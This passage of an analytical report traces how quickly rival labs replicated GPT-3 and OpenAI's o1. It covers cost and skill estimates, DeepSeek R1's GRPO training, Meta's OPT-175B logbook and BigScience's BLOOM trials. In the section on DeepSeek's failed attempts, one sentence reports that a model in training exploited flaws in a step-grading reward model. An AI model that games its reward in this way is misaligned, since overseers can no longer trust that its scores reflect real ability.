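With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00. Cottier looked for the cheapest combination with the same loss and found about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens:

6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a third of GPT-3's compute. Cottier estimated that the final run would cost only about $290,000 on a company's own A100s. The network would also be less than a tenth the size of GPT-3, so engineers could divide it among chips much more easily. Two models with equal loss can still differ on particular tasks, but the calculation suggests that one published idea reduced both the money and the skill needed.

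EleutherAI's volunteers trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, with an estimated 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 30 percent of GPT-3's compute, though Cottier writes that it is roughly three times as much, apparently by mistake. It is also almost 90 percent of the compute that the Chinchilla formula requires for GPT-3's loss, although EleutherAI was not aiming for that figure. The model still performed worse than GPT-3. Cottier thought that by December 2022 a group like EleutherAI could match GPT-3 if it collected about a trillion tokens of text.

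His forecast based on this lower cost is one of the few places where he put a number on expertise as a barrier. If money were the only obstacle, he expected about 100 more organizations to build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. He reduced this to 20 to account for the difficulty of finding skilled people. The reduction was based on intuition rather than measurement, but it shows that he considered expertise a substantial barrier even though he ranked it second.

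### How much skill a budget requires

Cottier turned the formula for a project's cost around to work out how skilled a team must be to train GPT-3 on a fixed budget. He called the result the talent factor:

required factor = (FLOP needed × rental price per FLOP) ÷ budget

team's factor = utilization ÷ (total-to-final compute ratio × price discount factor)

Utilization is again the share of top speed achieved, and the discount factor is the fraction of the full rental price the team pays. A team can afford the project if its own factor is at least as high as the required factor.

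In 2022 an A100 cost $2.93 an hour on Google's cloud. At its top speed it would perform about 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations in that hour, so each operation cost about $2.61 × 10⁻¹⁸. For GPT-3's computation this gives:

3.14 × 10²³ × $2.61 × 10⁻¹⁸ ≈ $820,000

The required factor is therefore 0.82 for a budget of $1 million and 0.082 for $10 million. Cottier matched teams to three budgets:

| Budget | Required factor | Utilization | Compute ratio | Discount factor | Team's factor |
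|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| $3 million | 0.27 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| $10 million | 0.082 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.095 |

Only a leading laboratory could reach GPT-3's level for $1 million. Cottier knew of no developer except Google, with PaLM, that had reached a utilization of about 0.5. A compute ratio of 2 also requires the team to know almost exactly how to train the model before starting. Cottier thought a startup could reach that level for $3 million if it had at least $10 million in capital and four engineers with a year's experience each. With $10 million to spend, four people with two years of experience between them would be enough, and that experience could come from models of only 5 billion parameters. Such a group would probably need a sponsor.

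Cottier was 70 percent confident in these implications, allowing for the budgets and the required skill to be off by a factor of two in either direction. The "talent factor" is also misleadingly named, because it partly measures wealth. He assumed that owning chips reduces their cost to 30 percent of the rental price, so a company can raise its talent factor by buying a data center, without becoming more skilled.

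EleutherAI's figures expose another weakness. The group reached 117 trillion operations per second on each A100, a utilization of 0.375, and spent two-thirds of its compute on the final run, which makes the compute ratio 1.5. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, provided the chips for nothing, so the discount factor was zero and the formula breaks down. If the volunteers had instead paid 63 percent of the rental price, their factor would have been:

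0.375 ÷ (1.5 × 0.63) ≈ 0.40

At that level of efficiency, a team could train GPT-3 for about $2.1 million. Yet Cottier also estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories could succeed with a budget of $2 million, and two people did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B. Either the necessary skill was less rare than Cottier believed, or efficiency at 20 billion parameters is a poor guide to efficiency at 175 billion. He favored the second explanation and expected that EleutherAI would have met unforeseen problems at the larger size. The formula doesn't account for such problems, although tacit know-how would matter most in solving them.

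### What published details saved

The developers of all nine models in Cottier's case studies published their architectures and hyperparameters. Cottier estimated that a full list of hyperparameters saves a copier 8 percent of the total compute cost, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 20 percent. For GPT-3, 8 percent would be about $440,000. EleutherAI took its settings from GPT-3's paper because it could not afford to search for its own. Cottier estimated in his detailed analysis that this saved two weeks, while Rethink Priorities' summary of the study gives a figure of one month.

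The 8 percent estimate assumes that a team without the list would search for good settings and find them. Leahy instead made reasonable guesses for his copy of GPT-2 and trained the full model, which had a perplexity on LAMBADA more than 12 times GPT-2's. An experienced laboratory can make up for a missing setting with some extra computation, but a missing setting can ruin the model for a beginner who has access to a large cluster for only a short time.

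Cottier's estimates of the delay caused by missing code differ between groups in a similar way. Five of the nine developers had not released their training software. He guessed that the lack of published code delayed EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by two months and Meta's OPT-175B by only two weeks, because Meta had more engineers with more experience. Skill doesn't explain all of that difference, however, since most of EleutherAI's contributors worked on the model in their spare time.

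## How long other groups took to match OpenAI's first reasoning model

A rival matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on many tests about four months after its release, although OpenAI had published much less about how it trained that model than about how it trained GPT-3. DeepMind, the fastest known rival to reach GPT-3's level, took about seven months.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, on 12 September 2024. That November, two Chinese companies released previews of their own reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its finished model, R1, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters. OpenAI had not described o1's design, so these companies had to work out how to emulate it.

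By November, Alibaba had caught up with o1-preview on one test. Its QwQ-32B-Preview solved 50.0 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, an American high school mathematics competition, compared with 44.6 percent for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 54.5 percent, well below o1-preview's 73.3 percent. The replication lag therefore depends on the subject tested.

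### When OpenAI had the method

Release dates don't account for the time OpenAI spent working on the method in private. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025) reports that Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on a team teaching its models to solve high school competition problems. In November 2023, rumors of a major breakthrough spread in the days before OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) mentions the rumors in its account of Q*, a project that OpenAI later renamed Strawberry and released as o1. The day before the board announced his firing, Altman told an audience that he had been in the room in the last couple of weeks when the company pushed forward "the frontier of discovery".

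The project was still under way the following year. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) cites an internal document that its reporters saw in May. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business*, reported that researchers hoped to launch the product that fall. Each of these dates gives a different lag:

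| Starting point | Date | Time until R1's release |
|---|---|---|
| Rumored breakthrough at OpenAI | November 2023 | about 14 months |
| Internal document on Strawberry | May 2024 | about 8 months |
| Release of o1-preview | September 2024 | about 4 months |
| Version of o1 in DeepSeek's comparison | December 2024 | about 1 month |

The 14 months probably overstate the lag, because they are counted from a research breakthrough rather than a finished model. All Global News's version of the TechCrunch report says that OpenAI set up a team to develop the approach further after the 2023 advances, and that this team's work contributed to o1. If OpenAI finished o1-preview between May and September 2024, the lag was between four and eight months.

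*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek had also started before o1's launch. It had tried reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. If the company's own account is accurate, DeepSeek had the main idea working on a small scale before OpenAI announced anything, so the four months do not measure how long it took to learn the method from scratch.

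### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve o1's chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Two graphs showed o1's AIME score rising smoothly with the compute used for this training and with the compute used for thinking before each answer. OpenAI also published examples of o1-preview's reasoning and described behaviors such as correcting mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and trying another approach when one fails.

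Competitors could infer from this that the approach worked and would probably improve with more compute. OpenAI did not say which learning algorithm, starting model or training problems it had used, or how much compute. It also showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original, and gave "competitive advantage" as one reason. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to keep other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning.

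Outsiders had to guess at what OpenAI had not disclosed about how it trained o1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* credited the model's success to a new training process and a large collection of examples that showed it how to reason at length. DeepSeek's experiments later showed that a model could learn to reason at length without such a collection.

OpenAI's earlier papers contained other clues. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* describes an experiment in which a language model wrote 100 solutions to a problem and a second model, called a verifier, chose the best. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model with 30 times as many parameters. Lightman and others later studied models that grade each step of a solution, an approach DeepSeek also tried but gave up.

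### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first used the simplest form of the method to train a model called R1-Zero. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had only been pretrained, and gave it problems with answers that software can check. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one and awarded 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. The researchers also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places, but they did not tell it how to reason.

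In each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to the same problem with one another. Each answer gets an advantage, a number that shows how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

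Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are:

correct answer: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The software then adjusts the parameters to make the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. A correct answer has a larger effect when it is rare. If seven of the eight had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only about +0.38.

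To keep the updates under control, GRPO maximizes the average of this expression over the group:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

A is the advantage, and ρ is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ within the stated limits, so once ρ for a good answer reaches the upper limit, raising the answer's probability further brings no benefit. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

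A group in which every answer is wrong teaches the model nothing about solving the problem, because no answer did better than the others. This is one reason the base model matters so much. V3-Base began with an AIME score of 15.6 percent. If a model has that chance of success on each attempt at a problem, the probability of at least one correct answer among 16 is:

1 − 0.844¹⁶ ≈ 0.93

With a 1 percent chance per attempt, it would be only about 0.15, and most groups would be useless.

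During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Sampling more answers from an ordinary model does not have the same effect. When Guo and colleagues took the most common answer among 64 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, its AIME score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several further stages. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of readable examples, which people and V3 had prepared from R1-Zero's output, and repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next it collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement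 learning covered both reasoning and general helpfulness. These stages added little mathematical ability, raising the AIME score by two points to 79.8, but they raised the score on a test of following instructions from 46.6 to 83.3.

### R1's scores beside o1's

DeepSeek took its figures for the December version of o1 from OpenAI's reports, because researchers in mainland China had difficulty using the model directly. The scores for o1-preview come from OpenAI's September announcement. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings.

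| Test | o1-preview | o1, December 2024 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 44.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench, recent programming problems | – | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | – | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | – | 47.0 | 30.1 |

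*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 measures for which DeepSeek had both scores. R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but slightly behind even o1-preview on the science questions. On AIME 2025, R1 solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 solved 80 percent. That competition took place after R1's release, so its problems could not have been in R1's training data, and memorization cannot explain R1's strength in mathematics.

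The large gap between R1 and o1 on factual questions probably has little to do with reasoning. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, scored 24.9 percent on SimpleQA and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 38.2, so most of the gap already existed between the companies' ordinary models. DeepSeek had come closer to matching OpenAI's reasoning training than to matching the factual knowledge in OpenAI's models.

### The attempts that failed

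A short account of a successful method can leave out much of the trial and error that preceded it. Guo and colleagues report that they first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, neither of which improved meaningfully on AIME. As the answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after it moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, which is also small but specialized in mathematics, and this suggests that size was not the only obstacle.

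DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, which grades the separate steps of a solution. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right. The model in training also tended to exploit flaws in the grader, and retraining the grader took extra compute. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that explores many possible continuations and estimates which are promising. But text allows far more continuations than chess does, and the researchers could not train a good enough model to guide the search. They said their failures don't prove that either approach is unworkable.

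Some of the difficulties depended on a single setting. PPO, the standard algorithm that GRPO simplifies, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the eventual reward. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ, a setting used to calculate the advantage, was 0.95, the default in most open-source software. PPO nearly caught up when λ was 1.0. A less experienced team that kept the default could easily have blamed the algorithm. Similarly, Guo and colleagues call the clip limit ε crucial, because too low a value makes training ignore many tokens and too high a value can make it unstable. They set it to 10 for the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning.

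DeepSeek's R1 paper put this experience in writing, but until January 2025 outsiders had to acquire it for themselves. Later attempts to reproduce R1 test whether the published recipe is enough for other teams.

### What the $294,000 covers

An expanded version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 after peer review, with DeepSeek's first published estimate of R1's training cost. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip, it breaks down as follows:

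| Part of the work | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This leaves out the base model, V3, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at a further $6 million or so. DeepSeek's figure for V3 is $5.576 million, so R1's additional training cost only about 5 percent as much. Neither DeepSeek figure includes salaries. The R1 total also excludes preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips, and the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The costs most relevant to learning are therefore missing, as they were from the records of GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

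Compute for V3's pretraining follows from the usual rule, with one change. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion take part in each prediction:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total to train and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for the later training. If that figure is roughly right, DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics with about a tenth of the compute, and a shortage of chips to train R1 does not explain its four-month delay. A shortage could still have slowed DeepSeek's experiments, which neither estimate covers.

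### What DeepSeek already had

DeepSeek could train R1 with little compute because it had already done the harder engineering for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pretraining run that took less than two months on 2,048 H800 chips. The company reports that the loss always recovered from any jumps and that its engineers never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. R1-Zero and R1 then needed only about 12 days of training on 512 chips.

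V3's engineers had to solve several problems at once. They stored many of the numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which saves memory and time but can introduce rounding errors. They were the first to show that this works on an extremely large model. Their DualPipe scheduling method lets chips exchange data while they calculate, which reduces waiting. They also wrote custom software for communication between machines.

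If too many tokens go to the same expert, some chips have too much work and others sit idle. The standard remedy is to add a penalty to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave each expert an adjustable number that affects only how often the network sends tokens to it. After every training step, the software lowers this number slightly for overloaded experts and raises it slightly for the others.

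Much of this carried over to R1. DeepSeek reused DualPipe for the reinforcement learning, along with V3's ability to predict several tokens at once, which generated answers faster. DeepSeek researchers had also introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, in an earlier paper. V3 took its basic architecture from V2, an earlier DeepSeek model. By the time DeepSeek published the V3 report in December 2024, it had also used an internal R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning.

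UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports that DeepSeek also had hardware early on, starting out with 10,000 A100 chips. It quotes Wendy Chang, a software engineer turned policy analyst, who thought that many of DeepSeek's techniques were not new but that "combining them successfully to produce a cutting-edge model is a remarkable feat". Her comment fits the idea of tacit know-how well, because the techniques were public and the skill lay in getting them to work together.

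### Common skill or accumulated skill

One reading is that the necessary skill was already common in 2024. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1-preview, and Epoch AI suggests that this may be a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success persuades others to work on something they now know is possible. Many laboratories were already interested. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. The method was also simple enough to explain in a few pages. When DeepSeek applied it to a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model, the resulting model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, close to the 50.0 percent scored by Alibaba's own preview model.

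On the other reading, DeepSeek built up the skill over a long period and only had to apply it after September 2024. Its failed experiments, its choice of settings and the stability of V3's training all support this. The four months would then cover only the last part of a much longer effort, as with EleutherAI's final project. "Years" may slightly exaggerate DeepSeek's case, since it released its first language models only in late 2023, though its researchers may have brought experience from elsewhere.

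The two readings can be reconciled. The step from a strong base model to a reasoning model was cheap and several teams could manage it, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had all trained large language models before. Their success shows that OpenAI's secrecy and experience gave it little protection from established competitors. It is much weaker evidence about a newcomer with plenty of money but no such history, because none of the three was that kind of company. DeepSeek may also have saved itself some work by training on OpenAI's outputs, though it denies having done so deliberately.

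## What Meta's OPT-175B logbook records

Meta's engineers kept a 114-page logbook of problems and decisions while they trained OPT-175B, their copy of GPT-3, and the company published it in May 2022. The logbook is direct evidence of what a capable team did not know when it started. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the model, suggests that other developers leave out such details because they make changes in the middle of a run and testing each one separately would be too expensive. Useful knowledge can therefore go unpublished even if it is neither secret nor hard to put into words.

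### A short project with a borrowed design

*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains notes on a talk about the project by Susan Zhang, the OPT-175B paper's first author. Five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months. They calculated that training would take about 33 days without interruptions, which left roughly two months to choose the design and settings. The team had prior experience to draw on, since Meta had already released ordinary language models with up to 13 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 1.1 trillion, and Zhang had worked on large-scale reinforcement learning at OpenAI.

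The team took most of its design and settings from the GPT-3 paper, partly to reduce the risk of instability. Some settings still differed:

| Setting | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 96 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00006 | 0.00012 |
| Period over which the learning rate rises | 375 million tokens | about 4 billion tokens |
| Batch size | grows from 32,000 to 3.2 million tokens | 2 million tokens throughout |
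| Limit on gradient size | 1.0 | 1.0, later 0.3 |

Zhang and colleagues changed the batch size mainly for efficiency but gave no reason for doubling the learning rate. A higher learning rate speeds up training but makes updates more likely to overshoot. A smaller batch adds to the risk because the software calculates each update from less text. A table in Huawei's technical documentation lists four other models trained with Adam, all larger than GPT-3, and none used a learning rate above 0.00006. Meta's team began with at least twice the learning rate of any of these models and later had to reduce it.

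### Ten false starts

During the first month, the team made about ten unsuccessful attempts. It began with settings from its own laboratory's earlier work, moved toward those in the GPT-3 paper, and often undid a change soon after making it. Then the engineers found a bug in their code for tensor parallelism, which divides a single matrix multiplication among several GPUs. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes built around the logbook, notes that the bug had made some of the earlier experiments worthless. The bug is weak evidence about the team's grasp of how language models learn, since ordinary software tests might have caught it.

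Experiments on smaller models were more useful for choosing the training text. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the engineers found that parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, made the gradients jump, so they left those parts out.

About a month into the project, the team used its best guesses to set up run 11, the first serious attempt at full scale. It soon abandoned that run and started a new series numbered 12. Along the way, the engineers replaced GELU, a function that each layer applies to its intermediate results, with the simpler ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. They also changed how the network represents each token's position and adopted a published equation that they expected to improve stability. The name of one run in the logbook, 12.52a, suggests that they changed or restarted the new series dozens of times.

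### Machines that broke down

Hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines. From this, Zhang and colleagues estimated that training had also restarted automatically at least 70 times. The team trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs, which would fill 124 machines at the usual eight per machine, so it replaced nearly as many machines as it was using at any one time.

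Many logbook entries are brief notes about this work, such as a reminder to swap out machine 68 or a record of a failure about 1,950 updates into a run. In an online discussion started by the user nharada, another reader quoted an entry about the cloud provider accidentally deleting the entire cluster while replenishing the spare machines.

Little of this required special knowledge of language models. People who run supercomputers face similar failures, and the team's main precaution was to keep a few spare GPUs. According to the course notes, the team had 1,024 GPUs, so the 32 not in use were probably the spares. An inexperienced team might not have thought of keeping spares at first, but the practice is easy to write down and copy.

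### When the loss diverged

Loss divergences were harder to deal with because the engineers had to diagnose them from indirect signs. Their most dependable remedy was to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate. The size of an update depends on both the learning rate and the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes as the parameters change. If the loss suddenly becomes very steep, a learning rate that was safe before can produce far too large an update. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32b*, compares this to a cliff and notes that if the cliff were perfectly vertical, the update would be infinite at any learning rate. A lower rate helps on less steep slopes. The team also had to return to an earlier checkpoint because the bad updates had already damaged the parameters.

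It was not obvious how far back to go. The engineers noticed that divergences tended to coincide with a collapse of the loss scale and a sharp rise in the final layer's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network calculates.

The loss scale matters because the team stored the parameters in FP16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 0.00000006 or larger than 65,504. Many gradients are small enough to round to zero, so the software multiplies the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a scale factor, then divides the gradients by that factor before the update. If a gradient becomes too large for the format, the software skips the update and reduces the factor. It raises the factor again after a period without trouble. A factor below 1 is a bad sign because it means the gradients are too large even without magnification.

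The team developed a rule for choosing a checkpoint from these two signs: the loss scale should still be at least 1, and the activations should shrink after the restart instead of growing without limit. An experienced engineer might make the same choice by feel, but within two months Meta's team had put part of that judgment into a sentence in a paper. Sometimes the engineers only reset the loss scale, which ended some divergences but not others.

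Early in the run they also tightened gradient clipping, which limits the gradient's overall size, or norm:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, limit ÷ norm)

Suppose an unusual batch produces a gradient with a norm of 3. With a limit of 1.0, the software shrinks it to a third of its size, and with a limit of 0.3, to a tenth. Gradients with norms below 0.3 are unchanged under either limit. Lowering the limit from 1.0 to 0.3 therefore reduced the influence of unusual batches. Zhang and colleagues reported that this helped with stability.

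An attempt to replace the update algorithm failed. The team was using AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Without that shrinkage and some minor corrections, the two algorithms change each parameter as follows:

plain SGD: change = −learning rate × gradient

Adam: change = −learning rate × average recent gradient ÷ √(average recent squared gradient)

Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, which gives parameters with small gradients larger steps. But if gradients have been small for a while and then jump, the average is out of date and the step can be too large. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such average, so it was reasonable to try. The loss soon stopped improving, probably because one learning rate cannot suit parameters whose gradients differ greatly in size, and the team went back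 to AdamW.

The engineers also installed a newer version of Nvidia's Megatron software partway through the run. Training became faster, and the activations became easier to control. Zhang and colleagues did not explain why the activations improved. The new version may have corrected an error or rounded numbers differently. A team replicating the model could repeat this fix by installing the same version, even without knowing why it worked.

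Meta's team might have avoided some of these difficulties by using bfloat16, another 16-bit format that the A100 supports. It is less precise than FP16 but covers a far wider range of numbers, so it usually needs no loss scaling. The format was already public, and Zhang called the failure to use it an oversight in her talk, according to Teague. Among models of similar or greater size whose format it gives, Huawei's table lists FP16 only for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, and bfloat16 for the rest. GPT-3 was trained on V100s, which did not support bfloat16. OpenAI's unreported experiments on loss scaling might also have helped Meta's team.

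### How much time the trouble cost

Lockwood, whose notes on OPT-175B compare several of Meta's figures, gives the total computation as 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP. Each GPU reached up to 147 trillion operations per second, or 47 percent of its theoretical top speed. At that rate, uninterrupted training would have taken:

4.30 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 147 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.95 million seconds ≈ 34 days

An ideal run using all 1,024 GPUs would have trained OPT-175B in 33 days. The team's plan used this figure, and Cottier's breakdown of the replication lag gives it as the "training time", although the actual training took longer.

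The total is higher than the usual rule would suggest, since 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is only 3.15 × 10²³. The difference probably comes from a method of saving memory. The software discards many intermediate results after making its predictions and calculates them again when it needs them to adjust the parameters. That raises the multiplier from 6 to 8:

8 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

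Attention, which the rule leaves out, would account for most of the remainder. If this is right, about a quarter of the computation was work repeated to save memory, and the 47 percent figure somewhat overstates the team's efficiency.

Training began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022, which is 63 days if both dates count. Zhang has elsewhere given the length as 56 days, and Lockwood could not account for the missing week. The cluster's effective uptime was therefore:

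34 ÷ 63 ≈ 54 percent, or 34 ÷ 56 ≈ 61 percent

Lockwood's range is slightly lower, at 51.7 to 58.9 percent. Either way, the run lost between three and just over four weeks. That includes time spent repeating work after the team went back to earlier checkpoints, and time when training ran below its best speed of 147 trillion operations per second. According to the logbook, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. If that price covers the whole cluster, the lost time was worth about $1.3 million to $1.7 million, which is close to Cottier's central estimate for the entire final run.

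The calculation also changes how to interpret Cottier's other figure for the project, 45 days of work apart from training. If the whole project took 78 days, training took 56 to 63 of them, which left only two or three weeks for preparation. Teague's notes record a month of false starts before run 11, so the project probably took somewhat longer than 78 days.

### Where the remedies came from

Zhang's talk and the OPT paper give enough detail to trace most of the remedies:

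| Problem | What the team did | Source of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Broken machines | Replaced them and resumed from a checkpoint | Standard practice |
| Bug in the tensor parallelism code | Corrected it | Ordinary debugging |
| Text that made gradients jump | Left it out | Trial and error on a small model |
| Loss divergence | Went back and lowered the learning rate | Known method, with timing and amount by trial and error |
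| Instability early in the run | Cut the clipping limit to 0.3 | Known method, with the value by trial and error |
| Collapse of the loss scale | Reset it | Trial and error, with partial success |
| Growing activations | Installed a newer Megatron | Unexplained |

Published methods gave the engineers many of their tools, but not the right time to use them or the right amount. The engineers had no formal procedure for deciding these things and mostly settled them by debate. *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (Fu, 2023) announced a later talk by Zhang, and the talk's abstract says the experimentation will look "rather haphazard" because there was too little compute to test every choice fully. The run is good evidence of tacit know-how, because people who had GPT-3's published settings and enough chips for the run still failed repeatedly, and succeeded by watching the run and intervening.

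The case is weaker evidence that tacit know-how is a high barrier. The team did not follow GPT-3's settings exactly, and its higher learning rate and use of FP16 may have caused some of the trouble. Closer attention to published information could have helped with both, although knowing which of the many published details matter takes some experience. More compute would also have helped, because the engineers could have tested their choices one at a time.

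According to the log, false starts took about a month and interruptions at most another. Even if inexperience caused all of this delay, learning during the project would explain only about two months of OPT-175B's 23-month lag, or a little under a tenth. Hardware failures caused part of the delay, so the true share is probably smaller. This estimate does not include what the engineers had learned from earlier models.

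Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced the release of the logbook and the training code so that other researchers could build on the work. The user nharada called the logbook "the true secret sauce" because it contained tricks that developers rarely publish. Zhang and colleagues treated the code as the final authority on many details because the paper might omit something they considered standard practice or had failed to notice. Collins's laser builders had the same difficulty describing their apparatus, but they could not hand out an exact copy of it.

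A logbook shows what worked in one particular run. Zhang was surprised that the best settings on A100s differed from those on V100s, and many of the problems were hard to reproduce with smaller models. Even for the same team, experience did not make the next model easy to train. Its 66-billion-parameter version, still unreleased when Meta announced OPT-175B, was little more than a third of the size of OPT-175B, but it needed several restarts and was even less stable.

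## What the BLOOM and EleutherAI training records show

BigScience and EleutherAI had less money and less experience training large models than Meta. BigScience trained BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, on a French state supercomputer. EleutherAI's volunteers trained models with up to 20 billion parameters. Both groups published code and notes as they worked, so outsiders can trace where much of their knowledge came from.

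### BigScience's first trial

The BLOOM project started when GENCI, a French public body, granted it time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered, from fields including machine learning, law and philosophy. Far fewer people ran the training. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI software, reports in *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* that it assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the work.

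In the summer of 2021, the engineers trained a 13-billion-parameter model as a first trial. Many of their problems had little to do with language models. Jobs sometimes waited 30 hours to run on the shared cluster. When a faulty GPU crashed one job overnight, the scheduler put the next job on the same broken machine, and that crashed too. Some checkpoint files were ten times too large because the software also saved unused memory, a bug that Microsoft's engineers later fixed.

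The loss jumped from 2.8 to 8.7 within about 20 updates and took some 500 updates to recover. The engineers discussed possible causes but never found a definite one.

### Looking for trouble at 104 billion parameters

BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models* describes the next trial, a 104-billion-parameter model made extra wide "to learn how to deal with training instabilities". Its width, the number of values it uses to represent each token, was 11,600. The engineers were uploading results by late September 2021, according to BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021).

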